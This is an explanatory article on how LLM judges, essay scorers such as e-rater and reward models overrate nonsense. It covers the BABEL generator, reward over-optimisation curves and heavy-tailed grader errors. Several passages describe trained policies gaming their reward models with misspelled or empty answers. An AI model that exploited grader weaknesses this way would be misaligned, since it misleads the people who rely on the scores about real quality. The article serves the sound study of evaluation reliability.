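# Nonsense text that AI judges rate highly

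## How language models grade text, and what counts as fooling one

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work by continuing the text they receive. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a text or to pick the better of two. Teachers, researchers and AI companies have used LLM judges to grade essays, exam answers, web pages and the output of other language models. Experiments have shown that some of these judges give high marks to empty phrases, irrelevant replies, garbled strings, and prose that sounds literary but makes no sense.

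Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models to mark short passages out of 10 for literary quality, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). Some passages were dull but described a scene, like "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." Others were loosely grammatical and full of atmosphere, but nobody could report what happens in them, like "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." The meaning of a model's marks depends on how it arrives at them.

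### Scoring formats

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the text to grade, C is the surrounding prompt with its instructions, ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model, and E is the output, which can be a score, a choice or a sentence. The formula has no separate grading mechanism. The model produces a mark the same way it produces any other words, by continuing the prompt, so anything in the prompt can raise or lower the mark, including the text being graded.

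In direct scoring, the simplest format, the judge gives a mark to one text at a time. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write out its reasoning and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other users prefer scales of 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Direct scoring needs only one call to the model per text. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it can miss small differences between two answers, and that the marks may shift when a different model is the judge.

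In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues ask the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. Lambert reprints their prompt in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten competing models to 4,950 for a hundred. Because the judgment is only relative, one of two worthless answers can still win, so some designers add a fourth option, which Gu and colleagues call a "both bad tie". *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, argues that a ranking alone fits poorly with an examiner's duty to give reasons and with grading against fixed criteria.

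A rubric is a written list of fixed criteria that the judge must apply item by item. Rubrics are attractive, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026), because they break one overall impression of quality into separate, readable parts. Lambert prints an example for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One of its ten items requires exactly five distinct artefacts, which is easy to check. Another requires that the answer convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery", and the rubric classes both as hard rules. A rubric's strictness is limited by its vaguest criteria and by the judge that applies them. Atmospheric gibberish might score well on the "intrigue and mystery" item, though it should fail a later one that requires clear and accurate communication.

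A judge can also check an answer against a reference, which is a solution supplied as correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. A judge can use a reference and a rubric together, as in the task that *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies, where it scores a student's mathematical solution. However, references cost money, and Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) add in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that many tasks have a great number of equally good outputs. A sentence submitted for its literary quality has no reference answer, so the judge has only the sentence, the instructions and what it learned in training.

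### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model also grades text, but without writing any words. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that predicts how well the answer would do if people, or another grader, compared it with a rival. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one the annotator chose. Then, as Lambert describes, they add a small layer to a language model to convert its internal state at the end of the text into a score.

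The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests between pairs. It assumes that every item has some hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network that can output any number, so one writes p as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the usual form:

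P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If both answers get the same score, the gap is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is 1/2. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability rises to about 0.73. With a gap of 3, exp(−3) is about 0.05 and the probability is about 0.95.

Developers train the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P for the answer that the annotator chose. This penalty is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the size of each pair's correction as 1 − P, so pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round change it a great deal, while pairs that it already separates correctly by 3 points barely change it.

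The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so no point on the scale means "worthless", and a reward of 4 is not a pass mark. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the penalty doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to the scores for another. It also has no term for text that nobody compared. If no annotator ever rejected a garbled answer in favour of a plain one, training has not directly set a score for garbled text, and the model extrapolates from the cases it did have. It may extrapolate well, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

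The distinction between judges and reward models has become less clear. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, describes a reward model that works through a rubric in words. The model was trained on the median score that several leading LLMs gave for each criterion, so that one judge's mistake would have little effect.

### Where the grades go

Much of the demand for AI judges comes from their low price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more and one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

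Leaderboards are the most visible use of AI judges. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, also describes an automatic benchmark with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The judge compares each model's answers to 350 prompts with those of the same older model, twice per prompt, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. A model gets 10 points for a win, 5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Decisive wins and losses count three times, and the model's score is the average.

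Grades also determine what future models learn from. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a collection of web text for training language models, used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers then trained a small, fast classifier to imitate those scores and used it to filter the full collection. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the same prompt, adding only a note of the page's language. Under this prompt, a page earns points one at a time. It can earn the second despite a "disorganized manner and incoherent writing style", while the fourth requires a clear and consistent style. Any page that the judge overrates may end up in the next model's training data.

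In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to a single request, scores them all with a grader and returns the top one. In rejection sampling, developers go further and train the model on the winning answers, which they commonly choose from 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, according to Lambert. This kind of selection magnifies a grader's rare mistakes. If a grader wildly overrates one answer in a hundred, the chance that thirty independent answers include at least one overrated answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. When they do, an overrated answer wins.

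In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers, and a judge or reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of batches or more. Developers have recently extended it to open-ended tasks by using rubric scores as the reward. If the policy happens to produce a kind of empty text that scores highly, training will make it produce more. This is a case of over-optimisation, in which the score rises while real quality falls.

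### Four kinds of nonsense

The evidence on fooled graders concerns several sorts of text that have little in common except their lack of content.

Random or shuffled words lack even grammar. Shuffling the plain passage gives something like "camera the raining was man a down street". A measure of fluency should catch this, and some graders have been trained to detect similar damage. Ito and colleagues describe automatic metrics trained on human-written texts labelled "good" and the same texts with words missing, labelled "bad".

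A grader can also be fooled by a short phrase that raises the mark of an answer without contributing anything to it, and the rest of the answer can be quite ordinary. People usually find these phrases by trial and error against a grader, by hand or with a program. Such a phrase may look as random as shuffled words, but unlike them it was selected because it raises the mark.

A content-free answer does not address the question. It may be a single punctuation mark, a stock opening such as "Let's solve this step by step" with no steps after it, or a fixed text that the sender submits to every prompt. The language is often faultless, and a grader that judges only fluency cannot tell that the answer fails to address the question. Comparing the answer with a reference answer makes this failure easy to detect.

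Pseudo-literary nonsense, like the passage about the cryptographic hash, has the vocabulary and rhythm of literary prose but no recoverable meaning. There is usually no question it could fail to answer and no reference it could contradict, and its grammar is adequate. That leaves surface cues, such as rare words and striking images, which often accompany good writing but don't make writing good.

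The defects differ, so results for one kind of text may not apply to another. A judge that rejects every shuffled sentence may still accept a colon as the solution to an equation. A reference answer that keeps the judge from accepting the colon does not help it grade a prose poem.

### What a convincing test needs

The way to measure a judge's failure depends on the grading format. If the judge accepts or rejects answers, the natural measure is the false positive rate, which is the share of worthless answers it accepts. If the judge gives marks out of 10, the measure is whether nonsense scores as high as a sensible text of the same type. If the judge compares two texts, the measure is how often the nonsense wins.

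The hard requirement to meet is that the texts be "of the same type." The two opening passages, as quoted, have fourteen words each but differ in almost everything else, including vocabulary, imagery, grammar and subject. If a judge marks the garbled one higher, any of these differences might be the reason. Matched texts change one thing at a time. A tester could replace single words of the plain passage with rarer ones, or scramble the word order of the garbled passage to see whether its vocabulary alone earns the mark. A third passage that is both literary and intelligible is also useful. A judge that ranks it first, the nonsense second and the flat description last overvalues ornate prose, and one that ranks the nonsense first has a worse problem.

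Repeated runs are necessary because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a score of 6 on one run and 8 on the next. Turning the randomness down, as Lambert notes many users do, makes the scores more consistent but not more accurate.

Running one judge a thousand times reveals little about other judges. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-made data has low noise and high bias, so a single judge can be wrong in the same direction every time. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes known biases in pairwise judges, which tend to favour answers in one position, longer answers and text they wrote themselves. A test should therefore include judges from more than one developer, and preferably nonsense that none of them wrote. For comparisons, Zheng and colleagues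 ask for each verdict twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

The wording of the prompt needs the same treatment. Gu and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt can make the results unstable. If an effect appears under one phrasing and disappears under another, it is due to the phrasing. The layout of a rubric also matters. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) report in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges tend to favour score options in particular positions in the list.

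Finally, for comparison, people mark the same texts under the same instructions without knowing where the texts came from. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) used human marks in a similar way, to find out whether a web-page filter's faults were its own or came from the LLM that labelled its training data. The comparison is barely needed for content-free answers, such as a colon given as the solution to an equation, because they are plainly wrong. It matters more for pseudo-literary nonsense, because readers disagree about literary quality and some of them like obscurity. If human readers also gave the garbled passage the higher mark, the judge would be reproducing a human taste, and it would be odd to call it fooled.

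## Essay-scoring software and the first reward models, 2014 to 2022

Software marked essays for decades before language models could. Ellis Batten Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s, accepted that a computer could not measure good diction, but it could count the words that did not appear on a list of common words, and students with better diction probably use more of those. Page called the quality a "trin" and the countable stand-in a "prox". Les Perelman, who ran writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that half a century later most scoring systems still seemed to work by adding up weighted proxes.

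### The e-rater formula

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) lists the second version's ten features. Four are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. An organisation feature compares the essay with a five-paragraph plan (an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion), and a development feature measures the average length of those parts. Two vocabulary features measure how rare the words are and how many letters they have. The last two compare the essay's words with those in earlier essays on the same topic that got high or low marks.

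E-rater combined the features in a weighted sum:

mark = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Here z₁ is the first feature's value, in standard deviations above or below the average essay, and w₁ is its weight. The other nine features follow the same notation, and the weights add up to 1. The constants a and b give the marks the same average and spread as a human marker's. Suppose every weight is 0.1. An essay five standard deviations above average on rare words and average on everything else then gets the same mark as an essay half a standard deviation above average on all ten features. A high enough value on one feature can make up for low values on the others, and none of the ten measures whether the sentences make sense. The two features closest to the subject matter, which compare the essay's words with those in earlier essays, had about 15% of the weight on average.

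Attali and Burstein did not think agreement with human markers was enough to validate an essay-scoring program. They pointed out that a program that looked only at length would agree with human markers almost as well as human markers agree with each other. They also discussed an old objection, that essay-scoring programs may work only on essays written in good faith, and cited a single published study of it, from 2001. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes that study, in which experts tried to write essays that e-rater would misjudge. The experts found it easier to get a mark that was too high than one that was too low, and they could get too high a mark just by repeating the same paragraphs.

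### BABEL

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, wrote a program that generated meaningless essays with the features that scoring software measures. They called it the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, and based it largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published. They met once a week and had it working in four weeks.

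The user enters up to three keywords, and BABEL places them and many rare words in grammatical sentence patterns. One essay about theatre includes the sentence "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life" and later calls theatre "the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". An essay about careers, which Perelman reproduces in *BABEL Generator*, contains the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" and the answer that "knowledge is vehemently and boisterously contemporary". The patterns recur from essay to essay. One essay uses the phrase "has not, and in all likelihood never will be" about careers, and another uses it about vacation.

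BABEL essays scored well on all four systems that the team could test. Pearson, which sells a fifth system, refused access because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". Education Week (2014) reported a score of 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile. The fullest results come from a practice website for the GRE, where e-rater scored essays from 1 to 6. Of 38 BABEL essays, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4, for an average of 5.3. The website's comments on top-scoring essays included "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

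The 38 essays were equally meaningless, but there was a clear pattern of longer ones scoring higher. E-rater accepted up to 1,000 words, so Perelman made long essays by interleaving the paragraphs of two BABEL essays on the same keywords. The four essays that got a 4 had between 481 and 536 words, and no essay shorter than 896 words got a 6. This was not a controlled test of length, and Attali and Burstein had tried to make their features largely independent of it.

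### The reply from ETS

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, agreed that the marks were far too high. They generated more than 106,000 BABEL essays for 100 exam topics across five writing tasks and scored them with e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new features for discourse coherence and grammaticality, lowered the marks somewhat on three tasks and barely changed them on a fourth. It did not change them on the fifth, where students compare two sources.

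In the actual GRE, a person also marks every essay, and a second person reads it if the first person's mark and the software's disagree. A BABEL essay would therefore probably not have kept its score of 5.

To explain the marks, Cahill and colleagues compared BABEL essays with real essays that had received similar marks from e-rater. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when the sets do not overlap. For word rarity, it was 1.00 on all five tasks, so BABEL's vocabulary was outside the range of the student essays in the sample. A human reader would find that suspicious, but in e-rater's weighted sum it counted as very sophisticated vocabulary.

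The same oddity made BABEL essays easy to detect. The researchers trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, and it separated 41,260 test essays into BABEL and real ones without error. It flagged 90 of 434,656 real exam essays, according to the paper's table. (The abstract gives 76, the count for one of the five tasks.) Human markers had given all but one of the 90 the lowest mark or none. ETS planned to use the classifier to send flagged essays to a human marker.

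Because the classifier learned from one program's output, its perfect record is no evidence that it could detect other kinds of nonsense. Cahill and colleagues recognised this and tried a more general measure. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words, and averaged the similarity of every pair of content words in an essay. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 on the five tasks, and real essays between 0.103 and 0.135. On four tasks the most cohesive BABEL essays only reached the level of the least cohesive real ones, but on the fifth the two groups overlapped considerably. The measure can detect words that do not belong together, but because it averages over all pairs, shuffling the words of a good essay would not change the essay's score.

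Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem that did not exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can still memorise long words and pad paragraphs. ETS researchers had tested a mild form of this in 2014 by replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the marks stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. In real exams, e-rater marked essays from mainland China on one GRE task more than half a point higher on average than human markers did. As a possible explanation, ETS researchers suggested that some students had memorised long, well-formed passages that a person would notice were somewhat off topic but e-rater would not.

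### "Calling Out Bluff"

Newer scorers learned from marked essays what to look for, which might have made them harder to fool. Kumar, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Calling Out Bluff*, tested five scorers on eight questions from a public collection of high-school essays. One, EASE, used features that its designers had chosen, and the other four were neural networks. Here are the average marks that BABEL essays received on three of the questions:

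| Scorer | Question 1 (2–12) | Question 5 (0–4) | Question 8 (0–60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 10 | 3 | 43.1 |
| LSTM network | 7.1 | 2.2 | 33.9 |
| SkipFlow | 6 | 1.3 | 21.9 |
| Memory network | 8.4 | 4 | 40.1 |
| BERT-based scorer | 10.8 | 3.8 | 53 |

Kumar and colleagues write that almost all the models gave BABEL's essays at least 60% of the maximum, but in their own figures two of the five, the LSTM network and SkipFlow, stayed below 60% on all eight questions. The BERT-based scorer was the most recent, and its developers had trained it to reject off-topic essays and essays with paragraphs in the wrong order. It still gave BABEL's essays at least 87% on every question, so its resistance to those two kinds of bad essay did not extend to nonsense. SkipFlow gave the lowest marks on seven of the eight questions, possibly because it has a component meant to capture coherence, although the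 scorers differ in many other ways.

The researchers also damaged real essays, for example by inserting song lyrics or shuffling the sentences, and asked 200 people to mark some of the damaged essays. About 92% of people lowered the mark for song lyrics, and 69% lowered it for shuffled sentences. On average across different amounts of damage, the scoring program EASE marked 82% of the damaged essays higher than the originals, while the LSTM network did so for only 7%. Training the scoring programs on damaged essays helped only slightly.

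These scorers agreed with human markers about as well as human markers agree with each other. Researchers usually measure this agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. They compute it on essays that students wrote in earnest, in which rare words and good arguments tend to occur together, so it can't show which of the two a scorer relies on. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), a later study of neural scorers, concludes that they treat an essay as a "bag-of-words" rather than a coherent text.

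### Summaries that pleased only the reward model

A reward model learns from people's choices what to score highly, so nobody can write out a list of its features like the one BABEL's designers could read for e-rater. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a list, because over thousands of rounds of trial and error the policy may find whatever the reward model overrates.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained several policies against it, optimising some much more heavily than others, and had people compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Moderate optimisation improved the human ratings. Further optimisation lowered them, even though the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more. For the most heavily optimised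 policies, its predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. Those policies wrote misspelled, breathless complaints and repeated the same odd phrases in summaries of unrelated posts.

### Gao's curves

Measuring the rise and fall precisely would take a very large number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the gold score along the way.

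They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from where it started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this as follows:

KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the optimised policy gives it, π₀(y) is the probability that the original policy gives it, and the average is over answers from the optimised policy. The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat. If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the KL is 0. The formulas for the gold score R are simpler in terms of d, the square root of the KL:

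- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is 0 for the original policy, and Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. The constant α sets how much quality the optimisation gains, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

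For best-of-n selection, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it doesn't have to be measured. The slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, the peak is at d = 2. The KL there is d² = 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers compared (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
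| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who saw only that score would prefer the best of 60,000 answers. But the best of 1,000 is actually no better than the best of 30. R declines slowly, returning to 0 at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers to reach.

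Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, because each step builds on the policy from the previous step. Its curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and R returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance, whatever the values of α and β. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. They also found that larger proxies gave higher peaks and less over-optimisation, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

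Gao and colleagues consider two explanations for the curves. In the first, the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed around 0. Among answers with a proxy score of s, the average true quality is s × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, on average half of any gain in the score is real and half is noise. This explains why true quality would rise less than the score, but true quality would never fall.

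They attribute the fall mainly to a second cause, which is that optimisation leads the policy to produce kinds of answers that were absent from the proxy's training data. A proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. BABEL similarly exposed e-rater to words rarer than any student used.

The gold model's resemblance to the proxies also limits the experiment. If the gold model and a proxy overrate the same garbled text, that text will look like a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' scores are substantially correlated, and that the set-up leaves out errors in human judgements.

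Later work has supported the shape of the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and derived a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. It explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model, and it uses GPT-4 as the judge instead of a gold model. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the share of comparisons that the policy won. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall. GPT-4 only measured the results, so the study does not show what would happen if a policy were trained to score well with it.

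### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers commonly try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the policy for drifting from the original model. They maximise the average reward minus λ × KL, where KL measures the drift and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Gao's experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It gave no better gold score at a given KL, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

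Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an output and X is the grader's error. The result depends on how often X is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

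Suppose, for example, the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of an output scoring above t. For t = 1,000, that chance is one in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises its average reward by at least about 10, with a KL of only about 0.15. If t is 1,000,000 and the policy produces such outputs one time in 100,000, the gain is still at least about 10, but the KL falls to about 0.0003. The policy can therefore get the same gain for almost no penalty by aiming at ever rarer and more overrated outputs. Its average quality hardly changes, because nearly all its outputs are the same as before.

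If the chance were instead e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, both policies would have a KL of about 10, and the penalty would work. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality can rise without limit as developers relax the penalty. They prove similar results for a system that keeps only outputs above a threshold, so the problem is not limited to KL penalties.

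Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, using two open ones, a small model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with each model, and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with Starling. The rewards looked light-tailed, except for Starling's on random strings, which were ambiguous. The researchers also used an automated search to find strings that Starling overrated. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. For these two models, garbled strings were a poor way to increase reward. But the search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, so it can't rule out one with a much higher reward.

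Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not have made Gao's gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent of quality. They give an example in which V is normally distributed and the grader is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs, but makes large random errors on outputs near the average. These errors are light-tailed and average out to zero. Yet as selection for reward gets stronger, the true quality of the selected outputs goes to 0, the original model's average, because the highest rewards go to mediocre outputs that the grader happened to overrate.

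This second route matters more for LLM judges. A judge that scores out of 10 can't have heavy-tailed errors, because no text can get more than 10, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But the judge can still give empty text a 10. In the training runs that collapsed in 2025, policies learned to get high scores from LLM judges with empty answers. These collapses look more like the result of errors concentrated in worthless text than of rare, enormous rewards.

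## Language models become judges, 2023 to 2024

Essay scorers are trained on marked essays, and reward models on pairs of answers with a recorded choice between them. In 2023 researchers began to skip this training step by giving a language model the instructions they would have given a human rater, and the model replied with a mark.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, say they were the first to propose using large language models in place of human raters. Their reason was that human evaluation is hard to repeat, because researchers can rarely hire the same raters twice, and raters who have already done a task may mark it differently the second time. Earlier research had also found that cheap raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could not tell stories by people from stories by GPT-2, a weak language model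 from 2019.

Chiang and Lee took 200 stories people wrote on Reddit and had GPT-2 write 200 more from the same prompts. Three English teachers and four language models rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the prompt. The teachers gave the human stories higher average ratings on all four criteria, and so did the two strongest models, ChatGPT and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The other two models showed no clear preference.

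Text-davinci-003 rated the human stories above GPT-2's, as the teachers did, but by a smaller margin. For cohesiveness, the teachers' averages were 4.29 for the human stories and 3.19 for GPT-2's, while text-davinci-003's were 4.54 and 4.26. It therefore gave high marks to stories that the teachers rated as middling. ChatGPT's gap was about as wide as the teachers', though it sometimes refused to rate likability on the ground that an AI cannot enjoy anything.

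The best-known figure on LLM judges comes from Zheng and colleagues, who compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with about 3,000 expert votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Agreement ranged from around 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart.

The same paper contains an early case of a judge rewarding padding. The researchers took 23 answers that included a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list, which added no information, in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two. Experts had raised their e-rater marks in much the same way in 2001, by repeating paragraphs.

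Later studies have not always found agreement this high. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares the verdicts of GPT-4.1, a newer judge, with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. When the voter and the judge both chose a winner, they chose the same one 2,298 of 3,400 times, or about 68%. GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, including cases where it found both answers poor, so it will usually name a winner between two worthless answers.

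### Whole systems and single stories

Two raters can give similar average scores and still disagree about individual texts. Chiang and Lee checked the individual stories with Kendall's tau, which is the share of story pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means that they agree on 60% of pairs and disagree on 40%. Between the teachers and text-davinci-003, tau was 0.12 to 0.22 for grammar, cohesiveness and likability, and about 0.4 for relevance. On likability, the teachers' agreement with one another was no better than chance or barely better, so there was little consensus for the model to match.

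*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) measured both kinds of agreement on the same 1,056 short stories, some written by people and the rest by various story-writing programs. Human raters had already marked the stories for relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. When the researchers compared marks story by story, the best LLM judge, a 13-billion-parameter model called Beluga-13B, had an average tau of only 0.25 with the human raters. When they averaged the marks for each system and compared the rankings of systems, the tau was 0.70. An individual human rater's tau with the human average was 0.73, which is slightly inflated because each rater's marks are part of that average.

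Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, had obtained a much worse result with professional readers. They took 12 stories from The New Yorker and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten experts, including writers, literary agents and creative writing teachers, judged the 48 stories on 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as pacing, originality and depth of character. Three experts judged each story. The New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's and GPT-4's about 30%, and GPT-3.5's about 9%.

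The three models then answered the same questions about the same stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared their answers with the experts' majority verdicts using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models' average kappa with the experts was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude. On the test for understandability and coherence, all three were below zero, some only slightly. The experts agreed moderately with one another on single tests, with an average kappa of 0.41 (in a version for more than two raters), and their totals for each story had a correlation of 0.69.

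Averaging explains much of the difference between 0.70 and 0.25. Suppose a person's mark for a story is the quality of the system that wrote it plus a part specific to that story and reader, and the judge's mark is the same system quality plus an unrelated part. If system quality has a variance of 1 and each of the other two parts has a variance of 3, the correlation between the two marks for single stories is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging each system's marks over 100 stories shrinks the variance of those other parts to 0.03 and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.03), or about 0.97. These numbers are only illustrative, because they are ordinary correlations and not Kendall's. But the judge in this example ranks the systems almost perfectly even though it does not distinguish a system's best story from its worst.

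Averaging cannot fully explain the near-zero result, because Chakrabarty's stories also came from sources of very different quality. A judge that merely recognised the New Yorker stories as better would have had a clearly positive kappa. The kind of difference probably matters, because a judge can penalise broken prose and still miss the flaws in fluent prose. Several of the programs in Chhun's collection were old and wrote visibly broken stories, and Beluga-13B gave one of these programs an average of 1.49 out of 5. The machine-written stories in *Art or Artifice?* were fluent, and the experts objected to clichés, missing subtext and pointless metaphors. One expert described AI sentences as having a "superficial shape that we associate with figurative language" but no meaning.

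The format may also have lowered the kappas. A judge that answers yes to every question has a kappa of 0, however many of the answers should be yes. The three judges had written three-quarters of the stories, so each was grading some of its own stories.

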